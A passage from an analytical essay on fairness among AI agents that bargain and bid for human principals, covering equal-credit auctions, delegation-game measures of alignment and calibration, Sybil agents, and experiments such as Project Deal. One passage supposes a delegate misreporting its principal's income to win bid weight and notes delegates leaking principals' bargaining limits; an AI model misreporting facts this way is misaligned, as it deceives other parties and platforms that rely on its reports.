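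The tax argument is therefore strongest when the winner pays and Ben shares in the proceeds, and weakest when a platform measures benefit by willingness to pay but never collects the money.

### Equal budgets in a currency nobody can buy

Another approach keeps bidding but stops income from affecting what people can bid. Ronald Dworkin, who argued that expensive tastes don't entitle anyone to extra resources, imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are worthless in themselves, and uses them to bid for the island's resources. The auctioneer adjusts prices until everything sells, and anyone unhappy with the result can ask for another round. The auction ends when nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own.

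Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest a version of Dworkin's auction for AI agents. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power, access to data and priority in a queue. In one scenario, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way in return for credits from the other, and can spend them on a request that matters more to its user. The fairness test is Dworkin's, that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, with any unspent currency counted as part of each bundle.

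Equal budgets work only if people have several things to spend them on. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and Ana can't buy more even though her salary is ten times Ben's. If the only thing for sale is tonight's computer time, both delegates will bid 100. With two evenings for sale at 100 credits an evening, each person has to choose one. In the earlier two-day example, Monday mattered more to Ana and Tuesday mattered more to Ben, so Ana buys Monday, Ben buys Tuesday, and neither would swap.

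This is the same division that range normalisation produced over the two days, and it has the same weakness, because Ben's credits don't show how much he cares about either evening compared with how much Ana does.

Food banks in the United States provide the best-known large test of such a currency. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 of them, used to offer each load to whichever food bank was next in line. In 2005 it began giving them a currency called shares, which they use to bid for the loads they want. The economist Canice Prendergast estimated in 2022 that the change raised the value of the food to the food banks by 21 per cent. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more food per client, by weight, than large ones, and total supply rose by more than 50 million pounds.

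Feeding America gives a larger budget of shares to food banks that serve more poor people. It judges need from facts about each area before the bidding starts, then uses the auction to find out which food banks want pasta and which want potatoes. The bidders are organisations with experienced human buyers, so the results don't show how well AI delegates would do.

Karma schemes are closer to Ana and Ben's situation because they involve repeated competition for the same thing. Suppose each starts with 10 points, and whoever wins the computer gives the other the points they bid. On Monday Ana has a deadline and bids 6, while Ben bids 2. Ana gets the computer and has 4 points left. Ben now has 16, so he can outbid her when he has a deadline. This discourages exaggeration, because points spent on an unimportant evening aren't available for an important one.

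Ezzat Elokda and colleagues tested karma in a 2024 online experiment in which people repeatedly competed for a resource that they needed urgently only some of the time. Karma improved the results overall, even though the participants had no training. It worked better when urgent needs were rare but intense than when they were frequent and moderate. It worked particularly well when participants simply chose between two bids.

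### What equal budgets leave out

Suppose Ben becomes ill and needs the computer four evenings a week to work from home, while Ana needs it for one. If they get equal credits, Ben will run out first. Dworkin recognised this problem and proposed an insurance scheme. It would set compensation by asking how much disability insurance people would buy if they had equal budgets and faced the same risk, then give that amount of cover to those who turn out to be disabled. A platform could similarly give Ben more credits, but it would have to decide how many, and his delegate would have a reason to exaggerate his illness.

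Credits may not even go to whoever is most pressed for time. Later in the *SCARCE* experiment, the coding agents close to their deadlines bid less than the others.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the resources it wins. If Ana can afford an agent that predicts which evenings will be cheap and Ben can't, her 100 credits will buy more than his. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to take part.

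Money spent outside the credit system can also give wealthier people an advantage within it. If Ana can rent a private machine on evenings when prices in credits are high, she can save her credits for other evenings. No rule about credits prevents this, and Dworkin's test won't detect the advantage if it compares only what people bought with their credits.

She might also offer Ben $50 for his credits. Tomašev and colleagues consider allowing users to exchange agent currency for ordinary money, subject to regulation. If anyone can do this, budgets stop being equal after the first trade, and Ana can again outbid Ben for everything. But banning these exchanges stops Ben from making a deal he wants, which is hard to justify to someone who is short of money. The case for a ban is stronger when the credits pay for something like medical appointments, where many people think money shouldn't buy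 a place in the queue, than when they pay for video editing.

### Who should know how rich a principal is

A delegate needs to know something about its principal's finances to spend money sensibly. If Ben spends $60 a week on food, his delegate shouldn't treat $60 as a small amount. The delegate doesn't need his bank balance, since he can tell it how much it may spend and what he would give up to save money. But a delegate that reads his email will probably see his payslips anyway.

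A seller's agent could use the same information to set prices. Suppose a firm rents out spare computer time that costs it nothing to provide, and all its customers are like either Ana or Ben. If one in ten is like Ana and the firm can't tell them apart, it does best by charging everyone $60, because charging $300 would bring in an average of only $30 per customer. Ana then gets something worth $300 to her for $60. If her delegate reveals her salary, the firm can charge her $300 and keep charging Ben $60. She loses $240 to the firm, and Ben gains nothing.

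Revealing incomes can also help poorer buyers. If half the customers are like Ana and half are like Ben, a firm that can't tell them apart will charge $300, because that earns it an average of $150 per customer, and Ben will be priced out. If his delegate can prove his income, the firm has a reason to offer him a price just below $60, which is better for both.

But once poorer buyers start proving their incomes, Ana's delegate can't protect her by keeping quiet. If buyers like Ben show payslips to get the discount, the firm can infer that anyone who doesn't is rich. A poorer buyer who keeps his finances private will then have to pay $300 or do without.

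Delegates may also reveal a principal's finances by mistake, as language models revealed bargaining limits in Liu's simulated negotiations. The safest precaution is to give a delegate only the information it needs for the deal, but it must still know its spending limit, which is what a seller most wants to learn.

Weighting bids by income gives Ana's delegate the opposite incentive, to make her look poor. If the delegate reports her income as $20,000, her bid gets the same weight as Ben's and wins by five to one. The platform would have to check incomes, perhaps through a third party that sees tax records and passes on only a weight for each bid. Even then, the result can reveal information about a bidder's income. If Ana knows the formula uses an η of 1.4 and learns that her $300 lost to Ben's $60, she can work out that his income is less than about a third of hers.

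Equal credits avoid this problem because the platform doesn't need anyone's income data. It would need information about people's circumstances only if it gave larger budgets to people with greater need.

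## When fairness among delegates yields fairness among principals

A platform that treats delegates alike, by giving them the same number of credits or counting their points equally, may still produce an unfair result for the people they represent. Sourbut and colleagues work out what else must be true for delegates who do well as a group to also achieve the best total for their principals. Their delegation games give each outcome both a score for every delegate and a utility for every principal.

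### Four measures of delegates

Two of their measures describe each delegate and two describe the group. All four run from 0 to 1.

*Individual alignment* is how closely a delegate's preferences match its principal's. Rescaling either set of numbers would leave the preferences unchanged, so we first put both on a standard scale. We subtract a constant, such as the average, and divide by the overall size of what is left (for example, the square root of the sum of the squares). The alignment is then

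1 − d/2,

where d is the distance between the two standardised lists. A delegate with the same preferences as its principal gets 1, and one with exactly opposite preferences gets 0. In the earlier case where five hours are worthless to Ana, her delegate scores X, Y and Z at 10, 6 and 0, but her own utilities are 10, 0 and 0. By straight-line distance, the delegate's alignment is about 0.69.

*Individual capability* is how well a delegate pursues its own score, given what the others do. The best available response gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the earlier example with two self-driving cars, a car that joins the jam on the motorway gets 1, because it scores higher there whatever the other car does.

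*Collective alignment* is how similar the delegates' preferences are. It reaches 1 only if they all want the same things. For Ana's and Ben's delegates, it is about 0.01, because one wants almost exactly what the other wants to avoid.

*Collective capability* measures how far the group overcomes the losses caused by each delegate looking after itself. For the cars, staying in the jam (a total of 6) scores 0, reaching an average total of 7 scores 0.5, and splitting up (a total of 8) scores 1.

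Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. A developer who has made a delegate perfectly loyal to its principal's preferences therefore knows nothing about how well it will work with other delegates.

### What perfect delegates guarantee

If every delegate has exactly its principal's preferences, and together they reach the highest possible total of their own scores, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals. Each delegate's scores are a rescaled version of its principal's utilities, so a change that helped one principal and hurt nobody would raise one delegate's score and lower none. That would raise the delegates' total, which is impossible because it is already at its maximum.

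This is a weak guarantee for Ana and Ben, since X, Y and Z are all Pareto-optimal. To be sure of the highest total for the principals as well, the delegates also need *calibration*. For each pair, let

r = size of the principal's scale / size of the delegate's scale,

with size measured as in the alignment calculation. The delegates are calibrated if r is the same for every pair. The principals' total is then r times the delegates' total, plus a constant, so the same outcome comes top in both. The common ratio doesn't have to be 1. If both delegates used scores ten times too large, the errors would cancel out.

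Now suppose that a point on Ana's scale is worth only a tenth as much, in real well-being, as a point on Ben's. In Ben's points, the numbers are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the delegates' scores | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Ana's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Total for the principals | 1 | 6.6 | 9 |
| Minimum for the principals | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The ratio is 0.1 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The delegates pick Y, but the principals' total is highest at Z, so Ana and Ben together get 2.4 points less than they would at Z. Each delegate would accept and refuse exactly the gambles its principal would, and neither has misunderstood its principal or bargained badly.

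Calibration is sufficient for the best total but not always necessary. Y has the highest total whenever one of Ben's points is worth between two-thirds and 2 of Ana's, so the delegates could have been somewhat miscalibrated without harm. The true figure here is 10, which is outside that range.

Whether Y is a mistake depends on the welfare function. The minimum rule picks Y for the principals, just as it does for the delegates, because X and Z each leave someone with 0. Someone who judges outcomes by the worst-off person would therefore see no loss in Y, and might well object to Z, which gives Ana nothing. The minimum rule can still disagree with the delegates if it compares expected utilities and lotteries are available. An 84 per cent chance of X, with Y otherwise, gives Ana and Ben about 0.94 each, which is better for Ana than the 0.6 she gets at Y. Because Ana's points are worth less,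 the sum rule gives Ben more time, while this version of the minimum rule gives Ana more.

### Weights that nobody chose

Real delegates haggle and seldom add up anyone's scores, but their settlements still imply a total that they maximise. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that, if lotteries are available, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of two people's expected utilities. The paper studies a single AI system that serves both people, which is not Ana and Ben's situation, but this result is about outcomes and doesn't depend on who chooses them.

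We can therefore work backwards from a settlement to the weights. If Ana's and Ben's delegates agree on Y, they act as if one of Ben's points were worth between two-thirds and 2 of Ana's. Earlier, the rental Ana would get if talks failed moved Nash's solution to a lottery between Y and X. That lottery maximises a weighted sum only if each of Ben's points is worth exactly two-thirds of one of Ana's, so Ana's better fallback puts Ben's weight at the bottom of the range. Sourbut and colleagues make the same point about delegates in general, and add that the weights might come from principals' instructions or from the rate at which goods exchange, "whether or not they are fair". For delegates that bargain, calibration means these implied weights match what each person's points are really worth.

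Fixed weights also assume that the principals agree about the odds. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob will share a cake of unknown colour, and a robot will divide it. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure it is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. To carry out this plan, the robot has to give more weight to whoever predicted the colour correctly, so it can't apply the same weights whatever colour it sees. Delegates for people who disagree about the facts could make similar bets, and a single ratio for each pair would no longer describe how they weigh their principals.

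### How much each failure can cost

When the delegates are imperfect, Sourbut and colleagues put an upper limit on the principals' average loss. It has the form

loss ≤ M + r* · (E + C) + R,

where M comes from misalignment, E from individual errors, C from failed cooperation and R from miscalibration.

M is the sum of the delegates' shortfalls in individual alignment, each multiplied by the size of the principal's scale and by a constant. The same degree of misalignment can therefore add more to M when the principal has more at stake.

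E is the difference between the average scores in the worst outcomes that self-interested delegates could settle into with and without mistakes. It can be large even when the mistakes are small. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which perfect delegates all get their best possible score, while delegates that are very slightly worse at responding to each other can end up with almost the lowest possible.

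C is the shortfall in collective capability multiplied by the gap between the best average score and the worst average that flawless but self-interested delegates could settle into. For the cars in the jam, C is 1, the difference between averages of 4 and 3. E and C are both measured in the delegates' points, and r* converts them into the principals' points. We may choose any r* between the smallest and largest ratios.

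R is the average, over all the pairs, of

(r − r*) · (delegate's score at the principals' best outcome − its score at the actual outcome).

In the example with Ana and Ben, M, E and C are all 0. If we set r* at 0.1, Ana's part of R is also 0. Ben's delegate would score 3 points more at Z than at Y, so R is half of 0.9 × 3, or 1.35. The actual loss is 1.2, which is fairly close to the limit.

R is zero if all the ratios are equal. With a suitable r*, it is also zero if all the delegates have the same preferences. For example, if Ana and Ben both needed the computer to run the same job, their weights wouldn't matter.

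The limit covers the worst case, so Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations to see what usually happens. They generated random games with about ten outcomes, held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, with 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the guaranteed limits became looser.

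The researchers simulated another 100,000 games to study calibration. When they set one player's ratio to 1.4 or 2 and left the other three at 1, the principals could lose out even if alignment was perfect and the delegates reached their own highest total. These simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show how often it matters in practice, because the payoffs were random numbers and no AI system took part.

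The car example shows how the different failures can look from outside. The passengers have their own preferences about the two roads:

| Route | Cars' scores | Cars' total | Passengers' utilities | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the motorway | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| First on the motorway, second by the beach | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| First by the beach, second on the motorway | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
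| Both by the beach | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The first car gives its highest score to having the motorway to itself, but its passenger would most like a quiet drive by the sea. Using a simpler measure of distance, Sourbut and colleagues put the first car's alignment at 1/3 and the second's at 5/6. The first passenger's utilities run from 2 to 4, a third of the spread of the car's scores, while the second passenger's run from 0 to 6, the same spread as the car's. By the paper's definition, the ratios of the passenger's spread to the car's are therefore 1/3 and 1, though its worked example prints them the other way round.

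If the cars cooperate perfectly, they will split up, but they have no reason to prefer either way of doing so. One way gives the passengers a total of 10 and the other gives them 6. If the cars do only half as well as they could, with an average total of 7, the passengers' total can be anywhere from 5.5 to about 9.1, depending mainly on which car is usually on the motorway. Good cooperation between the cars is therefore a poor guide to how the passengers will do.

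The unequal ratios don't cause this. Both passengers get their favourite outcome when the first car takes the beach road and the second takes the motorway, so perfectly aligned cars would choose those routes under any positive weights. Miscalibration can do harm only when principals' interests conflict, as Ana's and Ben's do.

### Fairness that carries over without calibration

Sourbut and colleagues' result concerns the sum. If the delegates follow a different rule, something else about the delegates and their principals has to match for the rule to give both groups the same answer. In every row below, we assume that each delegate has the same preferences as its principal.

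| Rule the delegates follow | What else must match |
|---|---|
| Highest sum | The relative sizes of the scales |
| Highest minimum | Who is worse off, whenever we compare one person's position with another's |
| Highest Nash product | What each person gets without a deal |
| No envy | Nothing |

Calibration doesn't help with the minimum rule. Adding ten to all of Ben's scores doesn't change his delegate's alignment or ratio, but it changes the minimum rule's choice from Y to X.

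Nash's rule isn't affected by rescaling, so it still picks Y when Ana's points are worth a tenth of Ben's. If the delegates don't envy each other's shares at Y, neither do Ana and Ben. Delegates that use these standards can be fair to their principals without knowing how Ana's points compare with Ben's. But Y gives the principals 2.4 points less in total than Z, so anyone who thinks Ben's larger gain should count will find these standards too narrow.

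### Four reasons for a gap

When delegates reach a settlement that looks fair by their own scores and turns out badly for their principals, the cause may be scale, misalignment, unequal skill or unequal circumstances outside the game. The delegates' scores are the usual ones in every row of this table:

| Cause | Ana's utilities for X, Y, Z | Ben's utilities for X, Y, Z | Delegates settle on | Better for the principals |
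|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0, 6, 9 | Y | Z, by the sum rule |
| Misalignment | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 9 | Y | X, by the sum rule |
| Unequal skill | 10, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 9 | X | Y, by either rule |
| Unequal circumstances | 60, 56, 50 | 10, 16, 19 | Y | Z, by the minimum rule |

In the misalignment row, Ana's delegate doesn't know about her six-hour job. More information about Ana would fix this, but it wouldn't help in the scale row, where the delegate already understands her preferences perfectly. There, the delegates need to know how Ana's gains compare with Ben's.

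In the row for unequal skill, the scores are accurate and comparable, but Ana's delegate talks Ben's into accepting X. The loss shows up in the total, which falls from 12 to 10. Often it doesn't. Suppose the seller of a used car would accept $12,000 and the buyer would pay up to $14,000. At $13,000, they gain $1,000 each. If the buyer's delegate is weaker and settles at $13,700, the seller gains $1,700 and the buyer gains $300, but the total is still $2,000. If a dollar matters equally to both, welfare regret is zero. The buyer's delegate may even count as perfectly capable, since accepting $13,700 is the best response to a seller that won't go lower. People who get worse deals because they have weaker delegates would find nothing in these measures to support their complaint. (Experiments have begun to show how large such differences can be.)

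The last row includes how well Ana's and Ben's lives are going apart from the computer. Ana is at 50 and Ben is at 10, perhaps because he is ill and short of money, and a point is worth the same to both. The delegates are aligned and calibrated, and Y has the highest total. But Ben is worse off than Ana in every outcome, so the minimum rule gives him all ten hours. His circumstances add the same constant to all of his utilities. This doesn't affect the alignment measures or the ratios, so an audit of the delegates' game could find nothing wrong.

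The causes can also offset each other. In the scale row, a more skilled delegate for Ben might have won him all ten hours, which gives the best total for the principals. Making the delegates equally skilled would then have made that total worse.

### What the account takes for granted

To calculate the ratios, we need the principals' utilities in a common unit. Sourbut and colleagues treat these utilities as given, but acknowledge that nobody has precise access to them or knows the right way to combine them. They note that the first passenger's narrow scale could mean that her preferences matter less. It could equally be an accident of how someone wrote down the numbers, and we couldn't tell which from her choices between routes. Normalising the delegates' scores doesn't solve this, because scales from 0 to 1 are calibrated only if the principals have the same amount at stake.

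Sourbut and colleagues tested how well an observer could estimate their measures from samples of play, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. But their simulated observer could see the principals' utilities for every sampled outcome, which a platform can't do.

They also assume full delegation, meaning that only the delegates act. Ana and Ben could sometimes repair a bad settlement themselves. When her points are worth a tenth of his, she loses only 0.6 by giving him her five hours, and he gains 3. If he can offer her something she values more than those hours, such as money, both will prefer the trade to Y. This works when they know each other and have something to trade, but it is less likely when thousands of delegates settle small matters that their principals never look at.

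Principals also choose what to tell their delegates, and may not want them perfectly aligned. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, for example, Ana may gain by understating her value to her delegate. The delegate is then misaligned by Sourbut and colleagues' measure, because it would turn down a price that she would be willing to pay, but she intended this. Dube found that principals in 60,000 random games could gain 1.17 points on average by misreporting their preferences to their own delegates, compared with 1.64 if they could make the delegate take any action. A mismatch between a delegate's scores and its principal's utilities is therefore not always a failure of the delegate.

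### When one person has several delegates

Sourbut and colleagues' model gives each person exactly one delegate, but real platforms may not. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had traced the agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. If a platform shared something equally among agents, someone with 88 of them would get 88 times as much as someone with one.

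Suppose Ana sends four delegates to ask for time on the computer and Ben sends one. If each delegate gets two hours, Ana has eight hours and Ben has two. The delegates have equal shares, so none of them envies another, but Ben would gladly swap his two hours for Ana's eight. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, proves a similar result for a market in which participants trade goods that can't be split. An allocation there can be free of justified envy among the registered participants but not among the people who own them. (Envy is justified, roughly, if the other party brought no more to the market.)

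If Ana and Ben have equal claims to the machine, the platform has to treat their delegates unequally to be fair to them. If it gives each of Ana's four delegates a quarter of the weight of Ben's one, hers get an hour and a quarter each and his gets five hours, so Ana and Ben have five hours each. This would look like favouritism towards Ben to anyone who saw only the delegates.

Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, derives this weighting in general. If a person controls m agents, giving each agent a weight of 1/m moves that person's share towards equality with other people's over time. A fixed quota for each person, shared by all their agents, prevents anyone from gaining by adding more. But a rule that ignores who controls each agent can't guarantee people equal shares when some have more agents than others.

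The platform therefore has to check identities to know which delegates belong to the same person. Some people will resist this, and Moltbook could not even tell whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a human running a script. Nag also considers making each additional identity cost more than its creator would gain from it. A fee does this without revealing who anyone is, but a $20 fee for an extra delegate would deter Ben, whose income is $20,000 a year, far more than Ana, whose income is $200,000.

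Treating delegates unequally can also be fair when one delegate acts for several people. In the auction that Tomašev and colleagues propose, each user gets the same budget, so a delegate for a family of four would have four times the budget of Ben's delegate.

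## Evidence on principals with unequal delegates

Even if every person has one delegate and the platform treats all delegates alike, some delegates will bargain better than others. They may run on a stronger model or have better instructions from their principals. Several recent experiments measure how much this changes what people get, mostly in dollars or points. They provide much less evidence on how those dollars or points affect people's well-being.

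### A market with two grades of delegate

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market, Project Deal, among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting anyone. Afterwards, each employee received a gift card for $100, plus the value of any sales and minus the cost of any purchases.

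The organisers ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to hand over the goods. Participants didn't find out which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey.

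Because chance decided who got which model in the mixed markets, the organisers could separate the effect of the model from differences between the people:

| Outcome | Effect of having the stronger model | How often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1 per cent |
| Likelihood that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7 per cent |
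| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0 per cent |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5 per cent |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 38 per cent |

The median price was $12, so each price effect is about a fifth of a typical sale price. Some gaps were much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

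The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate how much better they were at haggling.

Most of the price advantage comes from having a better delegate than the other side. On these estimates, an item sells for $5.13 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus. But if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents, because using Opus as the buyer lowers the price almost as much as using it as the seller raises it.

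### What the prices and the ratings measure

The price gaps show who benefits from a stronger delegate, but they don't show that total welfare has changed. As in the earlier used-car sale, the bike's buyer loses the extra $27 that the seller gains.

The extra deals are more likely to be a gain in total welfare, since both sides presumably prefer a trade to no trade. However, some of them may be deals that another person's agent would otherwise have made. The totals don't suggest that stronger delegates increased the number of deals across the whole market. The real market had 186 deals, and the other three averaged about 199, although one of those was also all-Opus.

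The equal $100 budgets don't make the dollar figures comparable between people, because participants could keep the money, unlike the credits that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

The survey asked people to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals averaged 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. So people did not see the weaker model's deals as less fair, even though those deals were worse for its principals. That isn't surprising, because $38 can look like a reasonable price for a broken bike even if a better agent could have got $65. An average near 4 can also hide unfair deals if some favour one party and others favour the other.

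The organisers also showed people what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets and asked them to rank the four bundles. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. That may be true, but 28 people are too few to show it, and the survey may have missed a real preference for the stronger model. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference, and at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant.

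The 11 people who preferred their Haiku result weren't necessarily mistaken. They were ranking everything they had bought and sold, and someone who got a thing they wanted could reasonably prefer that to a few extra dollars. In the real market, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a problem that his ranking might reveal but a price effect would not.

The rankings are therefore closer than the prices to what the principals care about, but they don't show how much anyone preferred one bundle to another. The satisfaction estimate compares each person's ratings in one market with their own ratings in the other. This avoids assuming that one person's 5 means the same as another's, but it also means that the estimate can't show who lost most. If the bike's seller needed the $27 for groceries and the buyer would never have missed it, we couldn't learn that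 from the prices or the ratings.

### Skill at instructing a delegate

People using the same model would still have unequal delegates if some were better at instructing it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota with other participants' agents. Each person wrote instructions for a buyer and for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

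The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at any price in between would split a $4,000 gain between them, and without a deal neither gained anything. The researchers paid each person a bonus based on their average gain as buyer and seller. This gave everyone the same goal, so differences in taste or attitude to risk should not have affected the results.

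Other participants negotiated directly with each other over the same car. They most often split the gain evenly, according to notes on a talk by Imas that Bronevetsky (2026) published. The agents' results also clustered at an even split, with another cluster at zero. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes the agents' results as "if anything" more spread out than the humans', and Imas's slides describe the humans' spread as similar or somewhat smaller.

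Imas gives a reason for the difference in an interview, Empiricrafting's *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*. People who disagree over a price often meet halfway, but the agents did so only if they were instructed to.

Some of the variation in results comes from chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. But Imas and colleagues found that a numerical summary of the wording of people's instructions accounted for 63 per cent of the variation. The personal characteristics they measured accounted for about 17 per cent, although the agents never learned who had written their instructions.

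The ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals has been called "machine fluency". Lacking it is worse than bad luck because it affects every deal. If Ben's agent gives a poor reply by chance and loses him $500 on one car, it may do better on the next, but if he writes poor instructions, he will keep losing. The total gain again does not change when the other side gains what Ben loses. Nash's product, which multiplies the two sides' gains, does change. It is a quarter lower when they gain $1,000 and $3,000 than when they gain $2,000 each.

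The people who do well with agents may not be those who bargain well themselves. According to Bronevetsky's notes, the gender gap in the person-to-person negotiations reversed when agents did the bargaining. Delegation may therefore reverse some existing advantages and create new ones.

Imas calls the study an existence proof, not a forecast. An interviewer objected that people's personal assistants will hand such tasks to specialist bargaining agents, so how people phrase their instructions will matter less. Imas agreed that designers could reduce the effect this way.

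### Why aggressive instructions made so little difference

Project Deal seems to contradict this study. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell their items. Buyers who gave this instruction paid 56 cents more on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and noted the tension with the findings of Imas and colleagues.

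But the two studies measured different things. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining. The playbooks in the car study could differ in many other ways, such as the opening offer, the size of each concession and when to walk away, so one playbook could be better than another that was equally aggressive. Claude also conducted all the interviews in Project Deal and asked everyone about prices, which probably helped people who would have left out important details when writing their own instructions.

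Anthropic's adjustment for asking prices may also hide part of the effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item sold, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. After the adjustment, their advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment is right if these sellers were selling more valuable things. But a high asking price is also a common bargaining tactic, and if aggressive sellers gained by asking for more, the adjustment removes part of the benefit of aggressive bargaining.

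The study also involved few people. Anthropic estimated that aggressive instructions raised the likelihood of a sale by 5.2 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 18.

Competition may explain some of the remaining difference. In the car study, each agent had one partner and $4,000 to divide. In Project Deal, a buyer who met a stubborn seller could choose among hundreds of other items, so agents had less to gain by being tough. Agents also had to find suitable trades among those items, which may be why the model mattered in Project Deal. In the car study, according to Imas's slides, better models made little difference.

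Other experiments also give mixed results on how much instructions matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for agents, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu (2026) say in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that this work points to prompt strategy as a central influence on results. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that additional prompting gave agents no advantage over a basic version.

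I think a detailed strategy can help a lot, while just telling a capable model to be tough does little. Testing this properly would require randomly assigning both models and instructions in the same market.

### When the stronger model gets the smaller share

In Project Deal, both models came from the same company and the stronger one got better terms. That doesn't always happen when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller bargained over the order size and payment, and only the buyer knew whether customer demand would be high or low. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree.

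Stronger models created more profit for the two sides to share. Pairs using the companies' top models achieved 98.9 per cent of the highest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest group. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the top models never accepted such contracts.

The split of the profit depended more on which company made the model. When buyer and seller used the same model, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. As a seller against other companies' top models, the top Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the profit, though it was about as good as they were at reaching efficient deals. Google's top model got 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller.

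Giving everyone the same delegate wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. If everyone used a Qwen model, people who mostly sell would tend to do worse than people who mostly buy. A calibration check would not reveal this gap, because both sides' scores are already measured in money.

These tendencies may change with the next version of each model, and the experiment used one common set of prompts. The principals were also imaginary firms, so the results measure how profit was divided but not how well anyone's life went.

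Patience had the largest effect on the division. The researchers gave each side a discount factor to represent its patience and told both agents both factors. A factor of 0.9 means that a dollar gained one round later is worth 90 cents now. The discount factors accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares caused by the experimental conditions.

Bargaining theory also predicts a large effect. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns making offers over how to divide $1, and each knows everything about the other. Let a and b be their discount factors, x Ana's share if she makes the first offer, and y Ben's share if he does. Ana has to offer Ben as much as he could get by rejecting her offer and making his own a round later, and the same is true in reverse. Therefore

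x = 1 − b · y and y = 1 − a · x,

which gives

x = (1 − b) / (1 − a · b).

If both factors are 0.9 and Ana goes first, she gets about 53 cents. If Ben's factor falls to 0.4, she gets 94 cents, but if hers falls to 0.4 instead, she gets 16.

People are usually impatient because of a deadline or an unpaid bill. A delegate can exchange offers in seconds, so it doesn't have to be as impatient as its principal. If Ben has to sell his car by Friday, he can tell his agent to bargain as if he had all year. This could help people who now accept poor terms because they need money quickly.

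But the agents in the experiment knew each other's discount factors, whereas a real buyer would have no reason to believe Ben's agent if it claimed to be in no hurry. Liang and Xu also found that the best setting depends on the model and on whether it is buying or selling. People who know how to choose it would have an advantage over those who don't, which is another effect of machine fluency.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

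People may also get different results because some let an AI agent bargain for them and others only ask it for advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Google model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made moves for the player. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

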